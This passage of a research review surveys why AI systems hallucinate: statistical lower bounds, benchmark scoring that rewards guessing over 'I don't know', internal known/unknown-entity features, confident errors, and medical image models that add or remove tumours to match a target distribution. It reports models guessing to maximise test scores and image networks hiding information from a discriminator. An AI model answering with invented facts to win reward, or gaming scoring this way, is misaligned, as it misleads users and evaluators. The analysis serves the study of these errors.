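The bound is almost exact for the model that spreads its probability evenly. It gives no information about the other two, one of which is almost always wrong and the other never wrong. A poorly calibrated model can therefore be free of errors, but poor calibration doesn't make a model more accurate.

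Kalai and colleagues derive a bound for a mixture of seen and unseen facts from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the data. With a singleton rate of 20%, a billion examples and a δ of zero, a model must get at least about 19% of birthdays wrong, and they describe an efficient algorithm that gets about 20% wrong. This closes the gap that the older bound left for birthdays. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

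The theorem also applies when the data contain the answer but the model is too weak to use it. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, which are "out of" in both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". It therefore gives "her mind" and "his mind" the same probabilities in both cases and must be wrong at least half the time. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues class DeepSeek-V3's error as a case of a poor model because no fact was missing.

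The theorem gives the same lower bound on the error rate for any system that fits the distribution equally well, whatever order it generates text in. LeCun argued that errors accumulate when a model generates one token at a time, and called for a redesign. By this theorem, a redesign would help only if it made the model better at telling valid responses from errors, or less closely fitted to the distribution.

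### Calibration and the option of abstaining

Calibration is the premise critics can most easily reject, and Kalai and colleagues defend it with an argument about pretraining. Suppose the responses above the threshold have a total probability of 0.6 under the model and 0.5 under the training distribution. Lowering their probabilities slightly and raising all the others would then reduce the training loss. The slope of the loss under this adjustment equals δ, the difference between the two totals, which is 0.1 here. Training should therefore make δ small, provided the network is flexible enough to make such an adjustment.

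This is a good argument for base models, which have had only pretraining. It is less relevant to chatbots, because they are then trained for other goals. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala point out that calibration on such questions isn't the same as calibration over factoids, which is often infeasible to measure. The newer δ is much easier to estimate, by comparing how many training texts and how many generated texts exceed the threshold.

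Neither paper concludes that all language models must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a system with a database of answers and a calculator that replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in their sense because people write "I don't know" less often than it does. A base model learns how often people abstain in its training text, which has little to do with how often the model lacks the answer. Kalai and Vempala note that a model is unlikely to end a sentence with "actually never mind, I have no idea" if its training data contain no such retractions.

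A model can therefore avoid errors by abstaining, but pretraining discourages abstention. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after later training because of how tests are scored.

### Innovation without calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucination just by giving up calibration. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. If all the training data are true, a model that hallucinates must innovate, because no false statement appears in the data. They prove that the converse almost always holds. A model that innovates hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/U, where K is the largest possible number of true statements and U is the number of unseen statements.

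The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Any unseen statement the model might produce therefore has at most a K/U chance of being true, where K is the maximum number of true statements and U is the number of unseen ones. If K is a million and U is a trillion, this chance is at most one in a million. Then, with 99% confidence, at least 99.99% of the probability that the model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones. A poorly calibrated model does no better, unless it stops producing unseen statements.

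This refinement replaces calibration with a simpler condition, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as the training data grow. The guarantee is much weaker when stated in terms of missing mass. Das and Srivastava's conversion reduces it by a factor of K + 1, so in the example a missing mass of 20% guarantees only that the error rate is at least 0.00002%.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumption about unseen statements. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays and lunches, but for language in general it would mean that almost any new sentence is false, including the correct inequalities that a model can derive from a rule. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that the framework also has no separate notion of truth. It counts whatever the source could produce as fact, so if the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that never appears there is a hallucination.

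They tested the idea with n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it. On artificial biographies that Miao and Kearns had designed to test the older theory, the share of new outputs exactly equalled the share of false ones. In the other test, on 2,350 customer reviews, a new output counted as a hallucination if a judge decided it could not be a review. The hallucination rate closely followed the rate of innovation for both human and AI judges. But the judges were deciding whether the text looked like a review, not whether it was true. N-gram models often write nonsense, so the review experiment is closer to a test of the off-manifold account than of factual error.

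### Error and breadth in an unknown language

Another branch of the theory doesn't use probabilities. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced it in 2024 as "generation in the limit". An opponent secretly chooses a language, meaning an infinite set of strings, from a known list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the generator must produce a string that the opponent hasn't revealed. The generator succeeds if, after some finite time, all its outputs belong to the language. Any output outside the language counts as a hallucination.

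A toy case with numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose the candidates are the set of all positive whole numbers and every set that leaves out exactly one of them. If 7 hasn't appeared yet, the examples don't show whether it is missing or the opponent will present it later. But at step *t* the generator can name a number larger than both *t* and every example so far. If 7 is missing, the generator makes no mistakes after step 7. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some method succeeds for every list of candidates, even if the generator never identifies the language.

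Their method may avoid errors by covering less and less of the language. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that this loss of breadth is unavoidable if breadth means being able to produce every unseen string of the language. In the toy case, the opponent holds back 7 while listing the other numbers. The generator must eventually rule out 7, in case the language does not contain it. The opponent then reveals 7, holds back a larger number, and repeats this for ever. Every number eventually appears, so the language is the full set, but the generator keeps ruling out numbers that belong to it.

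The theorem covers most of the interesting lists of candidate languages and any generator that writes token by token. It holds whether the examples are drawn at random or chosen by an opponent. If the generator doesn't need breadth, its chance of error can fall exponentially as the number of examples grows. A generator that also receives labelled examples of strings outside the language can have both breadth and accuracy.

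The conflict depends heavily on the definition of breadth. *Density* is the share of the language that a generator ever produces, averaged over longer and longer stretches of an ordered list. According to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), the original method can have a density of zero, but newer methods guarantee a density of one half for every countable list of languages while making only finitely many errors. No method can guarantee more, because the opponent may use the other half as examples, which the generator can't repeat. A density of one half still allows long gaps, but it is much better than the collapse that the earlier theorem might suggest.

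Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, allow a generator to keep making errors forever, but only at a limited rate. They prove that for some collections with too many languages to list, a generator can reach a certain error rate but no lower. They also prove that for one collection, an opponent can prevent the generator from ever being right. These worst-case results assume unlimited time and computing power, so they establish what examples alone can guarantee and don't predict any actual model's error rate.

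### Truthful data and the wrong model

Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, found that truthful data may not be enough to choose between two models. In their construction, one model produces random points in the left half of a line segment, and the other does the same in the right half. Every point in one half is true, but in the other half only a large but finite number of scattered points are true. The training data are all true and come equally from both halves.

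If there are enough scattered points, the training examples almost never repeat, so both halves look the same to the learner. It therefore picks the wrong model with probability greater than one third in at least one version of the problem, however many examples it has. The wrong model's output is essentially always false, because a random point on a continuous line has no chance of landing on one of finitely many points.

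A learner that isn't restricted to the two models could copy its training data, but to produce anything new without many errors, it needs some prior knowledge of what the facts can look like. Wu and colleagues express this knowledge through the VC dimension of the possible sets of facts, which is the largest number of items that can be true or false in every combination. If the VC dimension is finite, a learner with enough examples can keep its error rate low and still be as informative as the source of its data. A larger VC dimension requires more examples.

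For birthdays, the VC dimension equals the number of people, since one person's birthday doesn't restrict anyone else's. The guarantee therefore requires more examples as the population grows, which fits the missing-mass argument. For facts that follow a simple rule, the VC dimension can stay small however many facts there are.

### Distance from the data and detection

In both the statistical and off-manifold accounts, errors lie outside the support of the training distribution, but in the statistical account this is only because the training data are assumed to be free of errors. None of the theorems requires an error to be far from valid text. Kalai and colleagues leave out nonsense for simplicity, but their theorem still holds if nonsense is counted as another kind of error.

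In the construction of Wu and colleagues, a false output can lie outside the support yet very close to it. With 1,000 training examples, the construction needs well over two million scattered true points, so a false output is typically no more than about a ten-millionth of the segment's length from a true one. In the number game, a missing 7 has true neighbours on both sides, and the safe strategy is to move away from the examples towards ever larger numbers. A false birthday can also differ from the true one by a single digit.

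Wu and colleagues also define a relative hallucination rate, which comes close to measuring departures into regions of low density. It is the largest probability that a model gives to any set of outputs whose total probability in the data is at most ε. If the data are all true, the ordinary hallucination rate can't exceed this relative rate. A low relative rate therefore guarantees a low hallucination rate, but a high one doesn't show that the model is hallucinating, because it may be producing truths that the data lack. The guarantee no longer holds if the data contain common falsehoods.

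The accounts also differ over whether anyone could detect an error by comparing it with real text. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) consider a detector that sees only true statements and must eventually decide whether a model ever produces a false one. They prove that this is possible only when the detector could also identify the whole language from the same examples, which is impossible for most collections of languages. (Their illustration, the multiples of an unknown number, is an easy case, because the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually equals that number.) If the detector also sees false statements labelled as such, the task is possible for every countable collection.

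A detector that measures distance from real text uses only positive examples, so this result rules out any general guarantee for it. It could still work on a particular subject where errors lie far from the data. Das and Srivastava suggest such a measure for large training sets, which counts a statement as new only if its embedding has a cosine similarity below 0.95 to every training statement. On the reviews, where the errors were often nonsense, this worked about as well as exact matching. For birthdays, exact matching would be an excellent detector, since almost any date missing from the training data is wrong. A similarity threshold would probably miss most wrong dates, because the rest of the sentence stays nearly the same.

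## The guessing account: training rewards and the model's sense of what it knows

A base model that has never seen a person's birthday will usually make one up when asked, as the statistical account predicts. Developers then train the model further, partly to stop this, but chatbots still invent birthdays. On the guessing account, hallucination is mainly a wrong decision to answer. The model lacks the fact and could have said "I don't know", but it gives a plausible answer instead. For this account to be right, training and testing have to reward guesses. Something inside the model also has to distinguish facts it can recall from those it can't, or it would have no basis for abstaining.

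### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If an answer has a probability p of being right, answering scores p points on average and abstaining scores none, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove this for any beliefs a test-taker might have about the right answer. A model that picks a random date for each of 1,000 unknown birthdays can expect to score about 2.7 points while making about 997 false statements, whereas a model that replies "I don't know" every time scores zero.

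Taking points off for wrong answers changes this. If an error costs L points, answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty should therefore be

L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right scores an average of 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points by answering, so it should answer. At 70%, the average is 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 need penalties of 1 and 9. Giving 0.75 points for "I don't know", with no penalty for errors, has the same effect as the penalty of 3.

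Kalai and colleagues want each test question to state the confidence threshold for answering. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a bold model does better when the penalty is low and a cautious one does better when it is high, and developers have no agreed way to choose between them. If the question states the threshold, a single model can do best at every setting by answering only when its chance of being right is above that threshold. Some exams for people publish a penalty for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did.

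More accurate models would still face the same incentive. Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions can't be answered, whatever the model's size or access to search.

### What the benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten influential benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to mark replies to real user chats out of 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore get a lower mark than a fair reply that contains a hallucination.

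One of the nine, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports how far a model's stated confidence differs from its accuracy. But a model could get every question wrong and still have a perfect calibration score if it stated 0% confidence in each answer.

The way the main benchmarks score answers seems to have changed little since then. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) again report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most popular benchmarks favour guessing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (September 2026) examines four benchmarks and finds that none rewards abstention.

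Some specialised tests have adopted the idea. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) evaluates products that look up documents before answering, and takes off four points for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only above 80% confidence. The researchers did not tell the providers about this rule, because they wanted to measure how often each product abstains as sold. Such a test is useful to a buyer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that extra hallucination tests can't do much while the main tests reward guessing.

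### From test scores to the model's behaviour

The scoring argument shows what a test-taker should do to get a high mark, but not whether models guess because of the marking. The marking could lead them to guess in two ways.

Developers may choose which model to release partly by its scores. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors. But Kalai and colleagues note that o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would prefer o4-mini. When the question stated the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

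Training can also use right-or-wrong marking directly. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a question several times, and training makes the attempts with above-average marks more likely. Suppose that one of eight attempts is a lucky guess, six are wrong guesses and one is "I don't know". The lucky guess gets 1 and the other attempts, including "I don't know", get 0. The average is 1/8, so training makes only the lucky guess more likely. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* uses this mechanism to explain Yin's finding that training on school mathematics problems led to hallucination in tasks that involve software tools.

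If rewards cause guessing, different rewards should reduce it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tests this by adding a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. This is the most direct evidence that rewards affect guessing, although it doesn't show how much of the guessing in commercial chatbots comes from their own training rewards.

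Kalai and colleagues also tested whether scoring models by accuracy discourages developers from adopting a simple remedy. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The shares in the table are calculated from the paper's scores with and without a one-point penalty, and rounding could put them off by about a point.

| Model | Right / wrong / no answer | With the agreement check |
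|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the remedy improved the score of every model at every penalty. The improvement at a penalty of zero is less impressive, because there they changed the remedy so that it picked the better of the two answers and never abstained.

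Claude Opus 4.5 does not fit a strong version of the scoring argument well. It declined a third of the questions without any instruction to be careful, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told that only right answers count. Its usual caution therefore lowered its accuracy by nine points, and Anthropic released it anyway. Accuracy-based tests evidently influence developers but do not fully determine what they do. No one has yet shown that changing the major leaderboards would make models hallucinate less, since the SimpleQA experiment measured a remedy's effect on scores and did not test how developers would respond.

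### Features for known and unknown names

The guessing account also requires a signal inside the model that could support abstention. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses sparse autoencoders to look for one. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and many correspond to something people can recognise, such as a topic or sentiment.

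They asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names. A feature that is active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would have a separation score of 0.85. To find general features, they chose those with the highest minimum score across the four categories.

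The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the made-up player Wilson Brown, film "20 Angry Men" and song "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tested 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. Features for unknown names were active more often on these songs, and features for known names less often.

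To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction to its hidden states raised refusals to almost 100% in all four categories, and also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The patterns were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

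The features came from the base model, which had not yet been trained to refuse. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that later training probably connects refusal to a recognition signal that is already there. They also found that the unknown-name direction weakens the attention that later layers use to collect facts about a name, so it seems to interfere with recall as well as promote refusal.

### Refusal as the default

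In 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude declines to answer by default. Its researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays. As a chatbot, the model replied that it could find no record of such a person, but when it was just continuing a text, it answered "pickleball".

The researchers traced the refusal to a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks the chatbot something. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and allow the chatbot to answer "basketball".

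Interventions mostly supported this explanation. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make it refuse the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the pathway is probably only part of the mechanism.

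An error that arose without intervention fits the same pathway. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous image-recognition paper he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer. Recognising the name had apparently switched off the default refusal, even though the model couldn't recall a paper by him.

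So the signal seems to track whether a name is familiar rather than whether the model can answer the question. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a related case in which the model, in Arabic, confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering works on this false belief as it does on true ones.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) also attributes hallucination to a circuit that governs whether the model commits to an answer or abstains. An error in such a circuit would lead the model to answer when it should abstain, as the guessing account proposes.

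### Confident errors about facts the model can recall

Models sometimes answer wrongly even when they know the answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) kept only questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six. They then asked these questions again after a different introduction and collected the wrong answers. One introduction was a child's request for help with a school project, and the other was a story in which Alice quizzes Bob, the weaker student.

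They measured the model's certainty in three ways, the simplest being the probability of the first token of its answer. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In most of their tests on seven models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers had a certainty above the threshold. The largest model's certainty in its wrong answers was the same as that of a smaller model from the same family, or slightly higher. Chat training seemed to increase certainty in wrong answers. With the child's introduction, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the chat version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

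These figures are shares of errors on facts the model could recall, so they don't measure what share of all hallucinations is confident. Some confident errors are also unavoidable. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at a confidence of 0.9, about 100 will be wrong.

Simhi and colleagues tested whether the confident errors were noise by checking whether the same ones occurred with both introductions. For Mistral on one set of trivia questions, the overlap was 28%, compared with 5% for random selections of errors. If each introduction had produced 100 confident errors, about 44 would have appeared in both, rather than the 10 or so expected by chance. The errors therefore depend on the question, although this alone doesn't prove that the model is badly calibrated.

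The story about Alice and Bob is weaker evidence than the child's request. In the story, Bob needs only two right answers out of four, and guessing is better than not answering. A model that continues the story realistically might give Bob a wrong answer because it suits the character, and its high certainty would then be about what a mediocre student would say. The child's request contains no such cues and still produced confident errors.

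The model had just recalled the correct fact six times, so missing knowledge can't explain these errors. Simhi and colleagues tried three methods that abstain when certainty falls below a threshold, and all of them let through a substantial share of the confident errors. A stricter threshold would catch more of them but would also discard more right answers, because the model had low certainty in many of those.

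This limits what better marking can achieve. A penalty of 3 points per error gives a model reason to answer only above 75% confidence, but that helps only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. In the SimpleQA experiment, the four models responded to a stated rule. When the penalty was one point, stating it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the agreement check, so they would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 3, a score below zero means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, even though the question included the incentive to answer only above 75% confidence. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* calls this strong overconfidence.

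The guessing account therefore best explains errors that a model makes with low confidence. For confident errors, it must also explain why the confidence is wrong. Training rewards might be part of the reason, since chat training made the errors more confident, but Simhi and colleagues did not test which part of the training was responsible.

### Unfamiliar questions and ordinary answers

The guessing account differs from the off-manifold account, even though an unknown name resembles an out-of-distribution input. The name makes the question unfamiliar, but the answer can still be ordinary. "Michael Batkin plays pickleball" is the kind of sentence that appears in any local newspaper.

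Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. DeepSeek expanded it as "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude described a closed-end investment fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange, but the fund's supposed name doesn't match the initials. Although the abbreviation is obscure, sentences about investment funds are common.

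Even the input needn't be unusual as text. The unknown-name feature activated for "Michael Joordan", which is a strange string of letters, but also for "Wilson Brown", which is a common first name followed by a common surname. The question about Wilson Brown is unanswerable only because no basketball player has that name.

The features that Ferrando and colleagues found are also a problem for the idea that unknown subjects lead a model into a coverage gap, a region where its hidden states have no structure. These features respond the same way to unknown players, films, cities and songs, so at least part of the hidden state is well organised for unknown subjects. The rest could still be unusual, because the researchers searched for features that separate known from unknown names and did not measure how far the whole state lies from ordinary states.

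The steering experiment added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state itself, which probably pushed the state well outside its normal range. The model still wrote fluently, either refusing or inventing an answer, depending on the direction of the push. The experiment used random features at the same strength as a control for refusals, but it didn't compare how coherent the text was when states were pushed different distances.

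*PhantomBench* (2026) makes a similar separation in how it counts errors. It asks models about concepts that don't exist and counts every reply that doesn't abstain as a hallucination. A language model judges whether each reply abstains. When four people also judged 120 replies, the model agreed with the other judges at least as often as any one person did. Because the concepts don't exist, abstaining is the only acceptable reply, so the test doesn't examine whether an invented explanation looks like real text.

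Out-of-distribution prompts can still cause errors. Kalai and colleagues list them as a separate factor, with the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which is an odd choice because the riddle is well known. They also observe that the best models rarely produce nonsense. The unfamiliarity of a question may therefore help predict when a model will invent something, as it would for Michael Batkin. It would not help with Andrej Karpathy, whose name is familiar, or with a trivia question that the model has just answered correctly six times.

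## Realistic images that are wrong about their input

A language model can give an ordinary but false answer to an unfamiliar question. Image models make similar errors when they work from an input such as a scan. The result can look exactly like a real scan, unlike a picture of a hand with seven fingers, and still show a tumour that the patient doesn't have. If such an image lies among real data, leaving the data manifold can't be what makes it a hallucination, at least in the ordinary sense.

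### Tumours added and removed in translation

In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained networks to translate one type of brain MRI scan (FLAIR) into another (T1). They used 1,700 slices of synthetic brain scans, half with tumours, and kept 300 for testing. Every FLAIR slice had a matching T1 slice, so they knew what a correct translation looked like.

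The main example was CycleGAN, a method that doesn't need matching pairs for training. One network translates FLAIR scans to T1, while another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the translations from real T1 scans. Training pushes the first network to make the two indistinguishable, so the translations as a group come to match the distribution of the T1 training scans. A further network translates each result back to FLAIR, and CycleGAN penalises any difference from the original scan, which is meant to make each translation depend on its input.

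Half of the FLAIR training scans always showed tumours, but the researchers varied the share in the T1 training scans from 0% to 100%. If 80% of the T1 scans show tumours, faithful translations of 100 FLAIR scans would show tumours in only 50, and the discriminator could use the shortfall to recognise them as translations. The model can close the gap by drawing tumours into 30 of the 50 healthy brains.

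CycleGAN behaved this way. In place of a doctor, the researchers used a small classifier that labelled about 80% of test images correctly. The more tumours the T1 training scans contained, the more often the classifier found a tumour in the translations. When none of the T1 scans had tumours, the model removed tumours from the images of patients who had them, and when all of the scans did, it added tumours to the images of healthy patients. Training the model to translate images back to FLAIR didn't prevent this, and the researchers note that a network can store the information for reconstructing the original invisibly in the translated image.

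Two other methods, which train on matching pairs, did better. In one, the discriminator receives the input together with the output. Its translations more reliably preserved whether a tumour was present, although the pixel errors still changed with the share of tumours. The other has no discriminator and minimises the pixel difference from the correct scan. It was the least affected, and failed clearly only when it was trained without tumours and then had to translate one. But the comparison favours these two methods, because the share of tumours in their input scans changed together with the share in their target scans, so they were never trained on the mismatch that CycleGAN was.

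The study is also limited because the researchers trained only one model for each setting and no doctors judged how realistic the scans were. Still, random mistakes by the classifier wouldn't produce a steady trend across 11 models, and the published examples show the same tumour growing as the share rises.

These errors are hard for the off-manifold account to explain, because the model made them by fitting its target distribution. When the T1 training scans contain no tumours, a translation that wrongly removes a tumour closely resembles them, while the correct translation would be outside the support of their distribution. A detector that compared outputs with those scans would accept the false image and reject the correct one.

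Cohen, Luck and Honari advised against using translated scans for diagnosis without tools to verify them. They did not object to using the scans as extra training data for other models.

### Later findings in medical imaging

Similar errors occur when a model reconstructs or cleans up a scan instead of translating it. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reproduces two examples, a reconstruction with an extra sulcus (a groove in the surface of the brain) and another that has lost the evidence of a torn meniscus in the knee.

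*Hallucinations in medical devices* describes a model that sharpened a CT image with a quarter of the original resolution. The result contained two loops of bowel and some plaque-like features that did not exist, and these errors were evident only when compared with the reference scan. Older methods also cause errors, such as streaks across the image, but a radiologist can recognise those. The paper therefore includes plausibility in its definition of hallucination. It warns that an AI device could lead to worse outcomes than an older one even if it makes fewer harmful errors, because clinicians are less likely to catch the AI device's errors.

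*DREAM* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from nuclear medicine, where scanners record a radioactive tracer inside the body. They include false lesions in cleaned-up PET scans, and a PET scan generated from an MRI scan that shows too much glucose uptake in a region that matters for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. In one comparison, a diffusion model produced clearer anatomy than another network but also more false content. The paper notes that even expert readers may be misled without a reference scan.

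The mechanism that Cohen, Luck and Honari demonstrated doesn't need a deliberately unbalanced dataset. According to Xia and colleagues, a model may add lesions to healthy livers simply because liver lesions were common in its training data. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* (2025) lists distribution matching among the causes of false anatomy, along with limited or biased data, and notes that researchers still need standard ways to identify and measure these errors. Most of the evidence so far consists of individual examples, which prove that the errors happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

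Researchers also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Xia and colleagues call an added lesion a hallucination but classify the removal of a real one as a general error. By that definition, CycleGAN hallucinated when it added tumours but not when it removed them, although the same training method caused both.

### The trade-off between realism and accuracy

These errors have a more general explanation, which applies even to a perfect model. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, studied image restoration, where a program has to estimate an original image from a noisy, blurred or incomplete version. They separated two goals:

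- Low distortion means that the restored image is close to the original.
- High perceptual quality means that restored images, taken together, have nearly the same distribution as real ones. If the distributions are identical, an observer who has to say whether an image is real or restored can do no better than guess.

A program could achieve perfect perceptual quality by ignoring its input and returning random photographs, but its distortion would be very high.

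By contrast, the estimate with the lowest average squared error can be unrealistic, because it is the average of all the originals that could have produced the input, weighted by their probability given that input. If every original is −1, 0 or 1 and the program receives it with Gaussian noise added, this estimate might be 0.4, which is not a possible original. With photographs, the average is blurry, and Blau and Michaeli observe that it often "falls off" the manifold of natural images. A sharp image on the manifold can therefore be further from the original, on average, than a blurry image off it.

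Choosing the most probable original avoids the blur but also gives unrealistic results. Blau and Michaeli tried this on noisy images of handwritten digits, with some blank images mixed in. Each digit image had a probability of 1 in 59,400, while the blank image had a probability of 1 in 11. As the noise increased, the method returned more blanks.

"The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff" proved that realism trades off against accuracy for every measure of distortion. As the permitted distortion increases, the best achievable realism never gets worse. The curve relating the two is also convex, so when a method is already very accurate, making it a little more accurate means giving up a lot of realism. The paper compared 16 methods for enlarging photographs by a factor of four, and none had both the best realism and the best accuracy.

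For squared error, there is a limit to what realism can cost. If D_min is the lowest possible error and D_max is the lowest error compatible with perfect realism, then

D_max ≤ 2 · D_min

A program can always achieve perfect realism by sampling from the posterior, the distribution of possible originals given the input. Its error is then exactly twice the minimum.

### The cost of a perfectly realistic sample

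In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) proved a lower limit on the accuracy lost by making restored images realistic, using a stricter definition of realism than Blau and Michaeli, who compare the marginal distributions of restored and real images across all inputs. Under the newer, conditional definition, outputs are perfectly realistic only if their distribution for each input matches the posterior distribution of real images given that input.

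The paper measures uncertainty by entropy power, which for a single Gaussian number is just the variance. The inherent uncertainty of a problem is the entropy power of the original X given the input Y:

N(X|Y) = e^(2h(X|Y)/d) / (2πe)

Here h is the entropy and d is the number of values in the image. For a perfectly realistic output X̂,

N(X̂ − X|Y) ≥ 2 · N(X|Y)

The error of a perfectly realistic output therefore has an entropy power at least twice the inherent uncertainty, N(X|Y). Once the input is fixed, such an output is a fresh draw from the same distribution as the original, and independent of it. The error is the difference between these two draws, so its entropy power is at least the sum of their entropy powers, each of which is N(X|Y).

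For example, suppose the signal x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the measurement y is x plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. Half of the variance in y comes from noise, so the best estimate of x is y/2. If y is 2, the possible signals form a bell curve around 1 with variance 1/2. The best estimate is 1, and its error variance is 1/2. A posterior sample is a random draw from the same bell curve, so it might be 1.9 when the true signal is 0.3. The sample's variance of 1/2 adds to the signal's, so its error variance is 1.

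| Output for measurement y | Average squared error | Variance of all outputs (real signals: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, y/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rescaled estimate, y/√2 | 0.586 | 1 |
| Posterior sample, y/2 plus a random number of variance 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The rescaled estimate comes from a formula in Blau and Michaeli's paper. Taken together, its outputs have exactly the same distribution as real signals, but its error is only 17% above the minimum. Conditional realism therefore requires doubling the error, but matching the overall distribution of real signals does not. The rescaled estimate is not conditionally realistic because it always returns 1.41 when y is 2, whereas the possible signals are spread around 1.

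Between the two extremes, the lower bound on uncertainty is η · N(X|Y), with

η = 2e^(2P/d) − √((2e^(2P/d) − 1)² − 1)

where P is the divergence from the posterior. The factor η rises from 1 to 2 as P falls to zero. At P = 1, it is 1.04 for a single number and 1.75 for 100 numbers. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is harsher in high dimensions. That is partly a matter of units, because a divergence of 1 spread over 100 numbers is a much smaller discrepancy in each.

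They also tested programs that enlarge photographs or fill in missing parts, and found none with both low uncertainty and high realism. But one of their realism measures, HyperIQA, rates an image without comparing it to the original, so it is closer to marginal realism than to the conditional realism in the theorem. They treat uncertainty and hallucination as nearly the same thing, even though entropy power, their measure of uncertainty, can't distinguish an invented lesion from a few misplaced blades of grass.

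### World models and the redrawn maze

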